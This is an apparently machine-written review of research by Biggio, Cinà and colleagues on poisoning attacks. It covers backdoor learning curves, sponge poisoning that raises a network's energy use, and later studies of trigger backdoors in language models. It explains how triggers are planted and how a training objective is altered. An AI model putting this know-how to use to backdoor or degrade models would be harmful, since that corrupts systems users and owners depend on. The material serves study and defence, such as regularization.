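# Battista Biggio's research on backdoor and sponge poisoning attacks

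## Poisoning attacks and the papers by Biggio, Cinà and their co-authors

Battista Biggio is a full professor at the University of Cagliari, in Italy. He works on machine learning security, studying how an adversary can make a trained model fail and how the model's owner can prevent it. He belongs to the university's Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRALab), and in 2015 he co-founded a spinoff cybersecurity company, Pluribus One. He wrote *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov of the University of Tübingen. The paper showed that an attacker can calculate a false training example that seriously damages a classifier. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave it the Test of Time Award in 2022.

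Biggio's work on backdoors and energy use came out of a later collaboration with Antonio Emanuele Cinà, who wrote his doctoral thesis on poisoning, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2023), at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, with Marcello Pelillo as supervisor and Biggio as co-supervisor. In the acknowledgements, Cinà credits Biggio and his team with much of what he knows about attacks on machine learning, and thanks Biggio for teaching him to question his own ideas. Two of the thesis's five research questions are what makes a model vulnerable to poisoning and whether poisoning can do harm other than causing wrong answers. Each has its own chapter, which corresponds to a joint paper with Cinà as first author.

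*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) examines why some models learn a hidden trigger faster than others. Its seven authors posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2021, revised it the following March, and published it in the *International Journal of Machine Learning and Cybernetics* in 2025. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train a model that stays accurate while using more energy. Biggio and his four co-authors posted it on arXiv in March 2022 and published it under the same title in *Information Sciences* in 2025.

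### How poisoning works

Suppose a company wants software that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of parrots. It collects and labels a few thousand pictures, then trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is called the loss. Nobody specifies what a dog looks like, so the model learns whatever patterns in the pictures predict the labels, and training doesn't distinguish naturally occurring patterns from ones that someone planted.

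A poisoning attack tampers with a model's training data or training process to cause harm when the model is used. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with dogs and parrots in their short survey, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. The attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small percentage of the training pictures and labels them all "parrot". A model trained on these pictures still recognizes ordinary dogs, but it calls a dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. This is a backdoor attack, and the sticker is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. Two numbers measure the attack's success. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly, and the backdoor success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. A successful attacker keeps both high, so an owner who measures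 only clean accuracy has no reason to suspect an attack.

Other poisoning attacks need no trigger. An attacker can swap labels at random, marking some dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs, which shifts the model's boundary between the two classes and raises its error on inputs in general. The 2012 paper sought a more effective attack on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Biggio and colleagues copied a training example, flipped its label, and then moved the copy in small steps. At each step they computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the example would most increase the trained model's error. They could calculate it because a support vector machine's optimal solution shifts smoothly when a training point shifts slightly. The backdoor paper uses this idea too.

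Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each experiment. In the runs they show, one crafted image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The image of a 7 used against a classifier of 7s and 1s gradually straightened until it looked rather like a 1. These are large effects for a single example, but the training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew every image in them. Biggio and colleagues called such knowledge generally unrealistic, but defended the assumption as a worst case and pointed out that a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

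Attackers had corrupted training data before 2012. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, dates the first examples in computer security to 2006. Those early attacks relied on rules of thumb designed for specific applications. *AI Security and Safety*, an account of PRALab's research by the lab's own Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, therefore claims only that the 2012 paper presented the first poisoning attack based on gradients.

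### Wrong answers and unusable systems

Security researchers distinguish attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. An integrity attack leaves the system working for its ordinary users but makes it wrong on inputs that matter to the attacker. Backdoor attacks are of this kind, as are targeted attacks, which aim at one picture and need no trigger. An availability attack makes the system worse for everyone who relies on it. Until recently, availability attacks nearly always did this by lowering accuracy, as in the 2012 paper.

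A customer who tests a model before deploying it will notice low accuracy and reject the model. Cinà and colleagues therefore observe in the longer survey that an availability attack can get past such a test only if it harms something other than accuracy. Their example is sponge poisoning, which tampers with training so that the model uses more energy on every input while staying accurate. A model that is slow or uses too much energy can be as useless as an inaccurate one when it runs on a battery or has to react in traffic.

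How a model can be made costly without changing its answers depends on a detail of the arithmetic. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

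ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Activation sparsity is the share of a network's internal outputs that are exactly zero for a given input. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 1 and 3 outputs 0 because its weighted sum, −1, is negative. When the next layer multiplies that 0 by a weight, the product is also 0, so the multiplication is wasted work.

A zero-skipping accelerator is a chip that saves time and energy by omitting multiplications by zero. Cinà and colleagues report that classifying one colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 2 billion operations with ResNet18, a fairly small network, and 20 billion with the larger VGG16. They cite Albericio and others, who found that on average 44% of a network's operations involve a zero, and whose own accelerator processed images 1.37 times as fast by skipping them. Typical networks produce these zeros on typical inputs, but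 nothing in the chip guarantees them.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, were the first to exploit this gap between typical and worst-case resource use. A sponge example is a single input crafted to make a model use more energy or time to process it. The researchers observed that a network can do very different amounts of work on two inputs of the same size, and they identified two reasons.

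Some inputs require more computation than others for two reasons. The first is that language models cut text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and their workload grows with the number of tokens. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, but 7 with one typing mistake, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes becomes 16. The second is sparsity, the share of neurons whose output is zero. Some chips skip calculations with zeros, so they skip fewer when an input leaves fewer neurons at zero.

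Shumailov and colleagues used gradients to find such inputs when they had access to the model's weights. When they could only send queries, they used a genetic algorithm that kept the inputs that took the most time or energy. Language models frequently used 30 times as much of both. A 50-character text sent to Microsoft's Azure translator raised its response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect was much weaker on image models. An ordinary image network runs the same layers on every picture of a given size, so the attacker cannot increase the number of tokens and has to reduce sparsity instead. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the same method for image networks. The sponge poisoning experiments all concern image classification, so the factor of 30 does not apply to them.

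Sponge examples also take a lot of work to use, because the attacker must optimize each input separately and keep sending them for as long as the slowdown is to last. Reusing a few of them is risky, because a service that logs its queries can detect and block a user who keeps submitting near-copies. Cinà and his co-authors proposed sponge poisoning to avoid both problems. It makes the model itself wasteful, so inputs from the victim's own users cause the slowdown.

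### What the attacker controls

That convenience requires the attacker to have more power over the victim. The two surveys describe three situations in which poisoning can happen. In two, the victim runs the training but collects data from outside, either to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further on new examples). The attacker can then only insert or alter data. In the third, the victim hands the training over to somebody else, and a dishonest trainer can change anything about the procedure as long as the finished model passes the victim's accuracy test. The shorter survey treats federated learning as a special case of this, in which many participants each compute updates to a shared model on their own data, so a dishonest participant controls only some of the updates.

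The backdoor paper studies attackers who insert poisoned samples into the training set, although its analysis does not depend on exactly how the samples got there. The sponge paper assumes the attacker controls at least some of the training updates. This attacker leaves the pictures and labels unchanged but changes the training objective to reward energy use on part of the data, which someone who can only upload pictures to a website cannot do.

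Later writers sometimes blur the difference between supplying training data and interfering with training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks (whose neurons communicate in pulses), describes sponge poisoning as an attack by an adversary who controls a fraction of the training data. That would be more worrying than the attack in the original paper, because far more people can contribute data than can interfere with training.

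The surveys are fairly critical of their own field for assuming implausible attackers. Cinà and colleagues point to attacks on deep networks that work only if the adversary controls almost the whole training set, and find it "not quite surprising" that such attacks succeed. They also object to experiments in which the attacker knows in advance the exact picture the model will later see. Backdoor studies mostly add the trigger digitally, so they don't test whether lighting or camera angle would spoil it. This last criticism also applies to the group's own backdoor paper, where the trigger for handwritten digits is a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower right corner. For future work, Cinà and colleagues recommend studying attackers who have limited knowledge and control a small share of the data, and testing them against real applications and defenders who respond. The shorter survey answers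 no to the question in its subtitle, "Are We There Yet?", and lists impractical assumptions as the first open challenge.

Both surveys maintain that poisoning already happens in practice. Their examples include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive language from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to distort Google's image search. In these cases outsiders supplied bad data and no trainer was dishonest, so they are evidence for the weaker kind of attacker but provide little evidence for the kind that sponge poisoning requires.

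The group has nevertheless become more confident on that point. In 2022 they defended the sponge paper's assumption as "not uncommon in previous work", which only describes what other researchers had assumed. In the 2025 abstract, Cinà and colleagues call control over a few model updates "a likely scenario" when a company outsources training or uses federated learning, but they cite no incidents there to support this. Outsourced training is common enough to make the threat worth studying, but that doesn't show that anyone has abused it in this way.

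### Regularization and model complexity

For attackers who can only insert data, much depends on how readily the model absorbs a few strange examples. A very flexible model can bend its decision boundary around every oddity in the training set, mislabelled pictures included, and will then often do worse on new pictures. This is overfitting. Regularization restrains it by penalizing complex solutions during training. Instead of minimizing the loss alone, the training procedure minimizes

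L(D, w) + λ Ω(w)

where L(D, w) is the loss on the training data D for a model with weights w, and Ω(w) measures how complex the solution is, for example by adding up the squares of the weights. The number λ is the regularization strength. With a large λ, the model accepts some mistakes on the training data in exchange for a smoother boundary. With a small λ, it fits the data more closely. Other settings affect complexity too, and for neural networks Cinà and colleagues varied the size of the network and the number of passes that training makes through the data.

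A backdoor requires some of this flexibility. The model has to keep its ordinary rule for dogs and add an exception for dogs with yellow stickers, and a strongly regularized model may not be flexible enough to learn the exception. The idea of using regularization as a defence against poisoning goes back to work by Biggio and others in 2011. The longer survey reports that more strongly regularized classifiers tend to resist poisoning better but are slightly less accurate on clean data. The backdoor paper introduced the backdoor learning slope, a measure of how quickly a model starts to learn the trigger, to find out how much protection a given λ provides and how much accuracy is lost.

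## Backdoor learning curves: why some models learn a trigger faster

A given regularization strength protects a model less if the model can still learn the trigger easily. Cinà and colleagues measure how easily a model learns the trigger by gradually adding the poisoned samples to training and observing how soon the model responds to them.

### The curve and its slope

In their method, training minimizes

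L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λ Ω(w)

This is ordinary regularized training on the clean data D, plus a term for the poisoned samples P, weighted by β. At β = 0 the poisoned samples have no effect, and at β = 1 they count as much as clean samples. For each value of β, Cinà and colleagues train a model and compute its loss on test pictures with the trigger, treating the attacker's label as the right answer. The backdoor learning curve plots this loss against β. A real attack corresponds to β = 1, and the smaller values serve only for analysis.

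Cinà and colleagues illustrate the idea with points on a plane and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries. With λ = 10, the loss on points with the trigger became low only when β reached 1. With λ = 1, the boundary bent around the poisoned points while β was still small.

The steepness of the curve at β = 0 summarizes this behaviour in one number. Suppose a model has finished training on clean data, and the poisoned samples then receive a tiny weight. They pull the model's weights in some direction, and the rest of the training objective resists. The resulting small shift changes the loss on test pictures with the trigger. In a formula,

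dL/dβ = −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(poison)

g(poison) is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training samples, and g(test) is the gradient of the loss on the test pictures with the trigger. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. It measures how sharply the objective curves, and higher curvature makes the weights harder to move. If Ω(w) is the sum of the squared weights, the penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so a larger λ holds the weights more firmly in place and tends to flatten the slope.

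The derivation assumes that the weights remain optimal as β grows. This is reasonable for convex models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, because every local minimum of their training objective is also a global minimum.

The formula has a precedent in influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). An influence function estimates how the loss on one test sample would change if training gave slightly more weight to one training sample. Cinà and colleagues show that dL/dβ at β = 0 is the sum of these influences over every pair of a poisoned training sample and a test sample with the trigger. Influence functions describe only the start of the curve, which continues to β = 1.

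Because dL/dβ has no natural limits, Cinà and colleagues rescale it to obtain the backdoor learning slope:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ)

Because of the minus sign, faster learning gives a higher slope. A derivative of 0 gives a slope of 0, meaning the model does not begin to learn the trigger. Derivatives of −1, −10 and −100 give slopes of about 0.50, 0.94 and 0.99, so the rescaling separates slow learners well but gives all fast learners similar values just below 1.

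### Experiments on simple classifiers

Most of the experiments used pairs of classes from three image collections, such as 7 and 1 from MNIST (handwritten digits), airplane and frog from CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and tench (a fish) and truck from Imagenette (larger photographs). Each task had 1,500 training images and 500 test images, and the attacker usually poisoned 10% of the training data. Cinà and colleagues tested three linear classifiers (support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers) and classifiers with an RBF kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. For the photographs, they trained these classifiers on features from AlexNet, an existing neural network whose weights they left unchanged.

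The trigger was an 8 × 8 pixel patch on CIFAR10 and a pattern spread over the whole image on Imagenette. Each class had its own trigger, because a linear model cannot use one patch to push airplanes towards "frog" and frogs towards "airplane".

Model complexity made a large difference to backdoor success. In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues report that a ridge classifier for 7s and 1s had a backdoor success rate of 3% at λ = 1000 and 100% at λ = 1. For logistic regression, the rate was 28% at λ = 10 and 96% at λ = 0.01. Clean accuracy exceeded 90% at nearly every setting they tried on that version's two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. The paper's main finding is that some settings produce a model that is accurate on ordinary pictures but largely unable to learn the trigger.

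Strong regularization gave less protection on photographs. For airplanes and frogs, the backdoor's success rate was between 27% and 42% on the strongly regularized linear classifiers, compared with 92% to 95% on the weakly regularized ones. A two-class model that ignores the trigger gives the attacker's label only when it makes an ordinary mistake, which should happen less than 10% of the time here. Regularization at these settings therefore weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

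The paper is inconsistent about λ. The journal version defines λ so that a larger value means stronger regularization and a simpler model, which fits the numbers above. But one sentence places the robust region for linear classifiers at low regularization, which looks like a slip. Cinà and colleagues also illustrate which training images most influence a prediction, and report that many of these images contain the trigger for complex classifiers but not for simple ones. Yet the λ values they list would make the "simple" classifiers the less regularized ones.

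The second factor is the share of poisoned samples. When Cinà and colleagues raised it from 1% to 10% and 20%, the curves fell faster, while the loss on clean pictures stayed almost constant for flexible classifiers. The third factor is the size or visibility of the trigger. Models learned faster when the patches were twice as wide and high, or when the Imagenette pattern was more intense. Stronger triggers also narrowed the range of settings that made a model both accurate and robust, but they are easier for a defender to spot.

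To find out why complexity matters, Cinà and colleagues tracked how the weights changed as β rose. They measured the length of the weight vector, ρ, and its change in direction, ν = ½(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the original and current weights. ν is 0 when the direction is unchanged and 1 when it is reversed. In linear classifiers, ρ grew as the model learned the backdoor, and on the digit images the large new weights appeared in the lower right corner, where the trigger was. RBF classifiers with weak regularization and sharply curving kernels were already complex enough to learn the trigger without a similar increase in ρ.

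Simple arithmetic helps explain both this growth and the effect of trigger size. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the trigger has to add 18 to this score and all its pixels have the value 1. With 9 pixels, each weight must be 2, and the squared weights add up to 36. With 36 pixels, each weight can be 0.5, and the squares add up to 9. The larger trigger therefore adds a quarter as much to the penalty, so a classifier can learn it at a higher λ.

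### Results on neural networks

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on all ten classes of Imagenette. They trained each for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Because influence functions are unstable in deep networks, they estimated dL/dβ by subtracting the loss at β = 0 from the loss at a nearby value h and dividing by h. The table gives the slopes they reported for the smallest and largest h.

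| Network | Poisoned share | Epochs | Slope, h = 0.01 | Slope, h = 1 | Backdoor success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 42% | 96% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9169 | 72% | 98% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 53% | 97% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 81% | 99% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88% | 96% |
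| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9231 | 94% | 98% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9384 | 89% | 97% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9403 | 95% | 99% |

The success rates are consistent with the three-factor account. The larger network was more vulnerable than the smaller one in every comparison, and more poison always made the attack more successful. Longer training also helped the attack, but much less. With 5% poisoning, training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised ResNet18's success rate from 42% to 53%, whereas tripling the poison raised it to 88%.

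The slope is a poor guide to these differences. At h = 1, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.94 while the success rate more than doubles, and ranking the networks by slope sometimes gives the wrong order. ResNet18 with 5% poisoning and 50 epochs has a higher slope than the same network with 15% poisoning and 10 epochs, but a lower success rate (53% compared with 88%). The arctangent's squeezing effect is only part of the problem, because at h = 0.01, ResNet18 after 10 epochs has the same slope with 5% and 15% poisoning, even though the success rates are 42% and 88%.

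None of the networks fell into the accurate and robust region. The safest one still gave the attacker's label to 42% of the pictures with the trigger. Cinà and colleagues did not vary λ for the networks as they had for the simple classifiers, so stronger regularization might have done better. Still, their evidence for the region comes from two-class tasks and simple models.

### Regularization as a defence

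Cinà and colleagues advise designers to regularize as much as they can while keeping accuracy acceptable. In the preprint they describe this as accepting a small loss of accuracy, and in the journal version they call the loss negligible if the designer chooses the settings well. Regularization also needs no additional software. Cinà and colleagues cite Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who argued in 2023 that regularization is the only effective defence companies can apply without expensive changes to their training systems.

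The slope could help a designer choose the settings. In the preprint, Cinà and colleagues note that computing it does not require retraining each candidate model on poisoned data, which would speed up the search. The journal version omits this remark. The shortcut works for convex models but not for neural networks, where estimating the slope requires comparing models trained with and without the poison. The designer must also supply poisoned examples to compute the slope, and a model that resists those may still learn a larger or more visible trigger.

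The same account could also explain why several existing defences work. Pruning removes parts of a network, data augmentation trains it on altered copies of the images, and gradient shaping limits or blurs the effect of individual samples on the weights. Cinà and colleagues regard all three as ways of reducing complexity and say that earlier work had left it unclear why this helps against backdoors. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not test the three techniques.

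*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) supports part of it. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images, regularization and data augmentation together suppressed poisoning. Granziol penalized models whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly, and proved that this protection necessarily reduces their capacity to fit data. The loss of accuracy is therefore harder to dismiss as negligible in general, although a model may have capacity to spare on a simple task.

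### Later work on capacity

A few months after the first version of the backdoor paper, Manoj and Blum (2021) published a theory of spare capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorize while still classifying ordinary data correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for the inputs the attacker can create, and that none can succeed if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. These results match the idea that a model needs room for an exception to its ordinary rule. However, they establish only whether an attack is possible, not how readily a particular training procedure learns a backdoor, which is what the backdoor learning slope measures.

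Some evidence from language models is consistent with this. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while a related model with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives evidence against assuming that restricting a model's capacity always makes a backdoor harder to learn. It studies student models that pick up hidden traits from a teacher model's answers, including a backdoor that makes the model reply in French. The researchers limited the students' capacity with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model only through small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. The backdoor transferred most at the low ranks of 3 to 8 and least when the students could change all their weights. However, the full fine-tuning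 result comes from a single run, and learning from a teacher differs from inserting poisoned samples.

### Number, share and strength

Cinà and colleagues describe their second factor as the fraction of poisoned samples, but they trained all their simple classifiers on sets of the same size. Raising the fraction from 1% to 20% also raised the number of poisoned samples from about 15 to about 300, so these experiments cannot show whether the fraction or the number matters.

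In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

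*SilentCall* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The required number thus varies greatly between attacks, but in both studies adding clean data did little to weaken the attack. In *SilentCall*, clean data also taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, so an attacker who used too little of it produced a backdoor that was easy to notice.

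A stronger trigger can partly make up for fewer poisoned samples, and vice versa. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample, if strong enough, can backdoor a regularized linear model. The strength that guarantees success rises with more training data and stronger regularization, which fits the findings of Cinà and colleagues.

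Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how much stronger a trigger must be in a simplified model when an attacker poisons fewer samples. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong if the model's features stay fixed during training, but only about 3 times as strong if the model can adapt its features to the data. The photograph classifiers in the backdoor paper used fixed AlexNet features, so they may have been harder to backdoor than networks that learn their own.

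Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains only part of that finding. The poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for Souly and colleagues' largest language model than for their smallest. According to the formula, the largest model should have needed a trigger about twice as strong, yet the same attack worked equally well on both.

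A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker either. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the trigger in the training data but kept the trigger in the test pictures fixed. This matches an attacker who can put only a small sticker on a road sign. In both their theory and their tests on ResNet18, the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then declined as the training trigger got stronger. Very strong triggers make the poisoned samples so easy to classify that their loss almost vanishes, and the samples stop affecting the weights. The advantage of larger triggers in the backdoor paper therefore applies to attackers who can also use the larger trigger after the model is deployed.

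## Sponge poisoning: training a model to use more energy

Sponge poisoning needs no trigger once the model is in use, but the attacker must interfere with training itself, not just supply data.

### The victim and the attacker

The main scenario is outsourced training. The customer gives a company the training data and a minimum accuracy, and may also specify the network's design and when training should stop. The customer then tests the finished model on pictures that the company has never seen. Cinà and colleagues also consider a customer who limits the model's energy use because it has to run on a particular device. The attacker is either the company or someone who intercepts its exchange with the customer.

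Cinà and colleagues limit their attacker to 5% or 15% of the training updates, so that the results are also relevant to federated learning. Even 5% gives the attacker a steady influence, since on CIFAR10 it covers 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, and the attacker uses each of them in all 100 epochs. The attacker also chose the attack's settings by training complete models and comparing them. A single participant in federated learning could do this only by simulating the whole system. The preprint's experiments ran one ordinary training procedure and did not combine updates from separate participants, so they are only indirect evidence that the attack would work in federated learning.

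Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2025) say in *The SkipSponge attack* that sponge poisoning requires access to the training data and to the network's architecture, weights and gradients, and that it requires training the model from scratch. Cinà and colleagues leave for future work the case of an attacker who supplies a few training samples and cannot tamper with the learning algorithm.

An attacker who controls only the training data can make training itself take more computation. *Energy-Latency Attacks* describes an attack that adds samples that are hard to classify with confidence, so the model needs more epochs to reach the desired accuracy.

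### Rewarding neurons that fire

The attacker makes training minimize

L(D, w) − (sponge weight) × E(P, w)

The ordinary loss L(D, w) keeps the model accurate. P is the set of training pictures that the attacker controls, and E estimates how many neurons fire (output something other than zero) on those pictures. Because E is subtracted, training can lower the total by making more neurons fire. The sponge weight sets how much E matters compared with accuracy. Cinà and colleagues write it as λ, but it is not a regularization strength. They also divide E by the number of weights in the network, since a larger network would otherwise produce a larger E.

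Ideally, E would simply count the neurons that fire. Training cannot follow the gradient of such a count. A neuron's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as its output leaves zero and then stays there, so a small change to the weights usually makes no difference to the count. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth estimate. A neuron with output φ contributes

φ² / (φ² + σ)

and E is the sum of these contributions over all the layers. The small positive number σ determines how strongly a neuron must fire to count. With σ = 0.0001, the value behind most of the CIFAR10 and traffic-sign results, an output of 0 counts as 0, an output of 0.01 as 0.5 and an output of 0.1 as 0.99. An output of 10 counts as almost exactly 1. Once a neuron fires a little, training therefore gains almost nothing by making it fire harder.

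The attacker has to choose σ carefully. If σ is 0.1, an output of 0.1 counts as only 0.09, so the estimate largely misses neurons that fire weakly. If σ is 10⁻¹⁰, an output of 0.001 already counts as 0.9999, and the estimate is nearly as abrupt as the true count. Cinà and colleagues tried values across this range and found that fairly small ones worked best, while the attack became less effective towards both ends. They needed only 100 validation pictures to find good settings, and repeating the search with more than 10,000 gave almost the same results.

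The algorithm is a small change to ordinary training. It starts from random weights and goes through the data as usual. For a picture outside P, it takes a normal step that reduces the loss. For a picture in P, it also computes the gradient of E and takes a step that both reduces the loss and increases E. This requires an additional pass through the network for each picture in P, so an attacker who controls 5% of the pictures does roughly 5% more computation than an honest trainer.

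### Why the earlier energy measure fails

Shumailov and colleagues had instead crafted sponge examples by increasing the ℓ2 norm of the network's activations, the square root of the sum of their squares. This favors larger outputs over additional nonzero ones. Suppose two neurons output 1 and 0. Doubling the first output raises the sum of squares from 1 to 4, while switching the second neuron on at 0.1 raises it only to 1.01. Yet only the second change gives a zero-skipping accelerator more work. With the new estimate, doubling the first output adds almost nothing, and switching on the second neuron adds 0.99.

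Rewarding a large ℓ2 norm also conflicts with weight decay, which penalizes a neural network's squared weights, because large outputs tend to need large weights. A neuron can fire at 0.1 with small weights, so the new estimate avoids most of this conflict. Sponge examples avoid it entirely because they don't change the weights.

Cinà and colleagues tested this reasoning by running their attack with the ℓ2 norm. Energy use never rose more than 1% above that of the clean model, and it usually fell. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the larger network's accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 18.9% when the attacker controlled 5% of the updates, and its energy use dropped by a quarter. The smaller network's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 47.8% with 5% of the updates but was almost unchanged, at 76.1%, with 15%, which suggests that training with this objective is erratic.

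### Energy and accuracy under the attack

In their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet18 with about 11 million weights and VGG16 with about 138 million. They used three datasets: CIFAR10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA, which they divided into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile). The researchers expected the very uneven class sizes in GTSRB and CelebA to make it harder to raise energy use while keeping accuracy high.

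They estimated energy with the accelerator simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. The energy ratio is the estimated energy with zero-skipping divided by the energy without it, so a ratio of 1 means zero-skipping saves no energy. The table gives the preprint's results for an attacker who controls 15% of the updates and uses a sponge weight between 2.5 and 10. The energy increase is the sponge model's energy divided by the clean model's. The last column gives the largest possible increase, which is 1 divided by the clean model's energy ratio.

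| Images | Network | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, sponge model | Energy ratio, clean model | Energy ratio, sponge model | Energy increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 0.689 | 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
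| GTSRB | VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The attack worked in all six cases. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, which a customer without a clean model for comparison would probably not notice. On VGG16 with CelebA, zero-skipping saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it.

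Cinà and colleagues conclude that large models such as VGG16 are especially vulnerable, since their energy use rises most. The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a clean VGG16 produces more zeros than a clean ResNet18 and so has more savings to lose. Both networks lost roughly the same share of those savings, about two thirds on CIFAR10, 85% on GTSRB and 95% on CelebA, so the dataset mattered much more than the network.

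It is less clear why CelebA is so vulnerable. Cinà and colleagues suggest that larger images may help the attack, because their CelebA images were 64 × 64 pixels and the others were 32 × 32. But CelebA also had more than three times as many training images as either of the other datasets, and fewer classes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of image size.

Raising the sponge weight had the most effect on the CIFAR10 models, which were harder to attack. At a weight of 1, their energy ratios were only 0.81 to 0.85, while both CelebA models already had ratios of about 0.95 or more. Higher weights closed much of this gap, but at very high values the loss on validation images became unstable and accuracy fell.

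The share of updates the attacker controlled had little effect on the energy ratio. Raising it from 5% to 15% never changed the ratio by more than 0.012, and at a sponge weight of 1 it slightly lowered the ratio in five of the six cases. Extra poison made much more difference to backdoor attacks, probably because a model can learn the backdoor only from the poisoned samples. Sponge poisoning changes how neurons respond to ordinary pictures, and a neuron that fires on a few thousand of these will probably fire on similar ones too.

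### Which layers change, and why accuracy can rise

Cinà and colleagues compared the share of firing neurons in each layer of the clean and sponge models. Convolutional layers, which compute weighted sums over small regions of an image, hardly changed, because their sums are almost never exactly zero even in a clean model. The increase came from the ReLU and max pooling layers. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small block, so after a ReLU layer it outputs zero only when the whole block is zero, and a single firing neuron in the block makes the output nonzero.

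In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, the attack raised the share of neurons firing in the first ReLU layer from about 50% to about 90%, but in the last by only about 10 percentage points. On CelebA the attack strongly affected all the ReLU layers, and in VGG16 some reached 100%.

The rise in accuracy on CelebA is more surprising. It was even larger with the weaker attack, where a sponge weight of 1 and 5% of the updates brought VGG16 to 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for the clean model. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that a model that uses more of its neurons can give each a smaller weight, which makes its decision function smoother. Weight decay would add to this effect by shrinking the outputs while the attack keeps them above zero. If so, the attacker's reward acts as a kind of regularization. They propose developing it into a regularizer that lets a model use its full capacity without overfitting.

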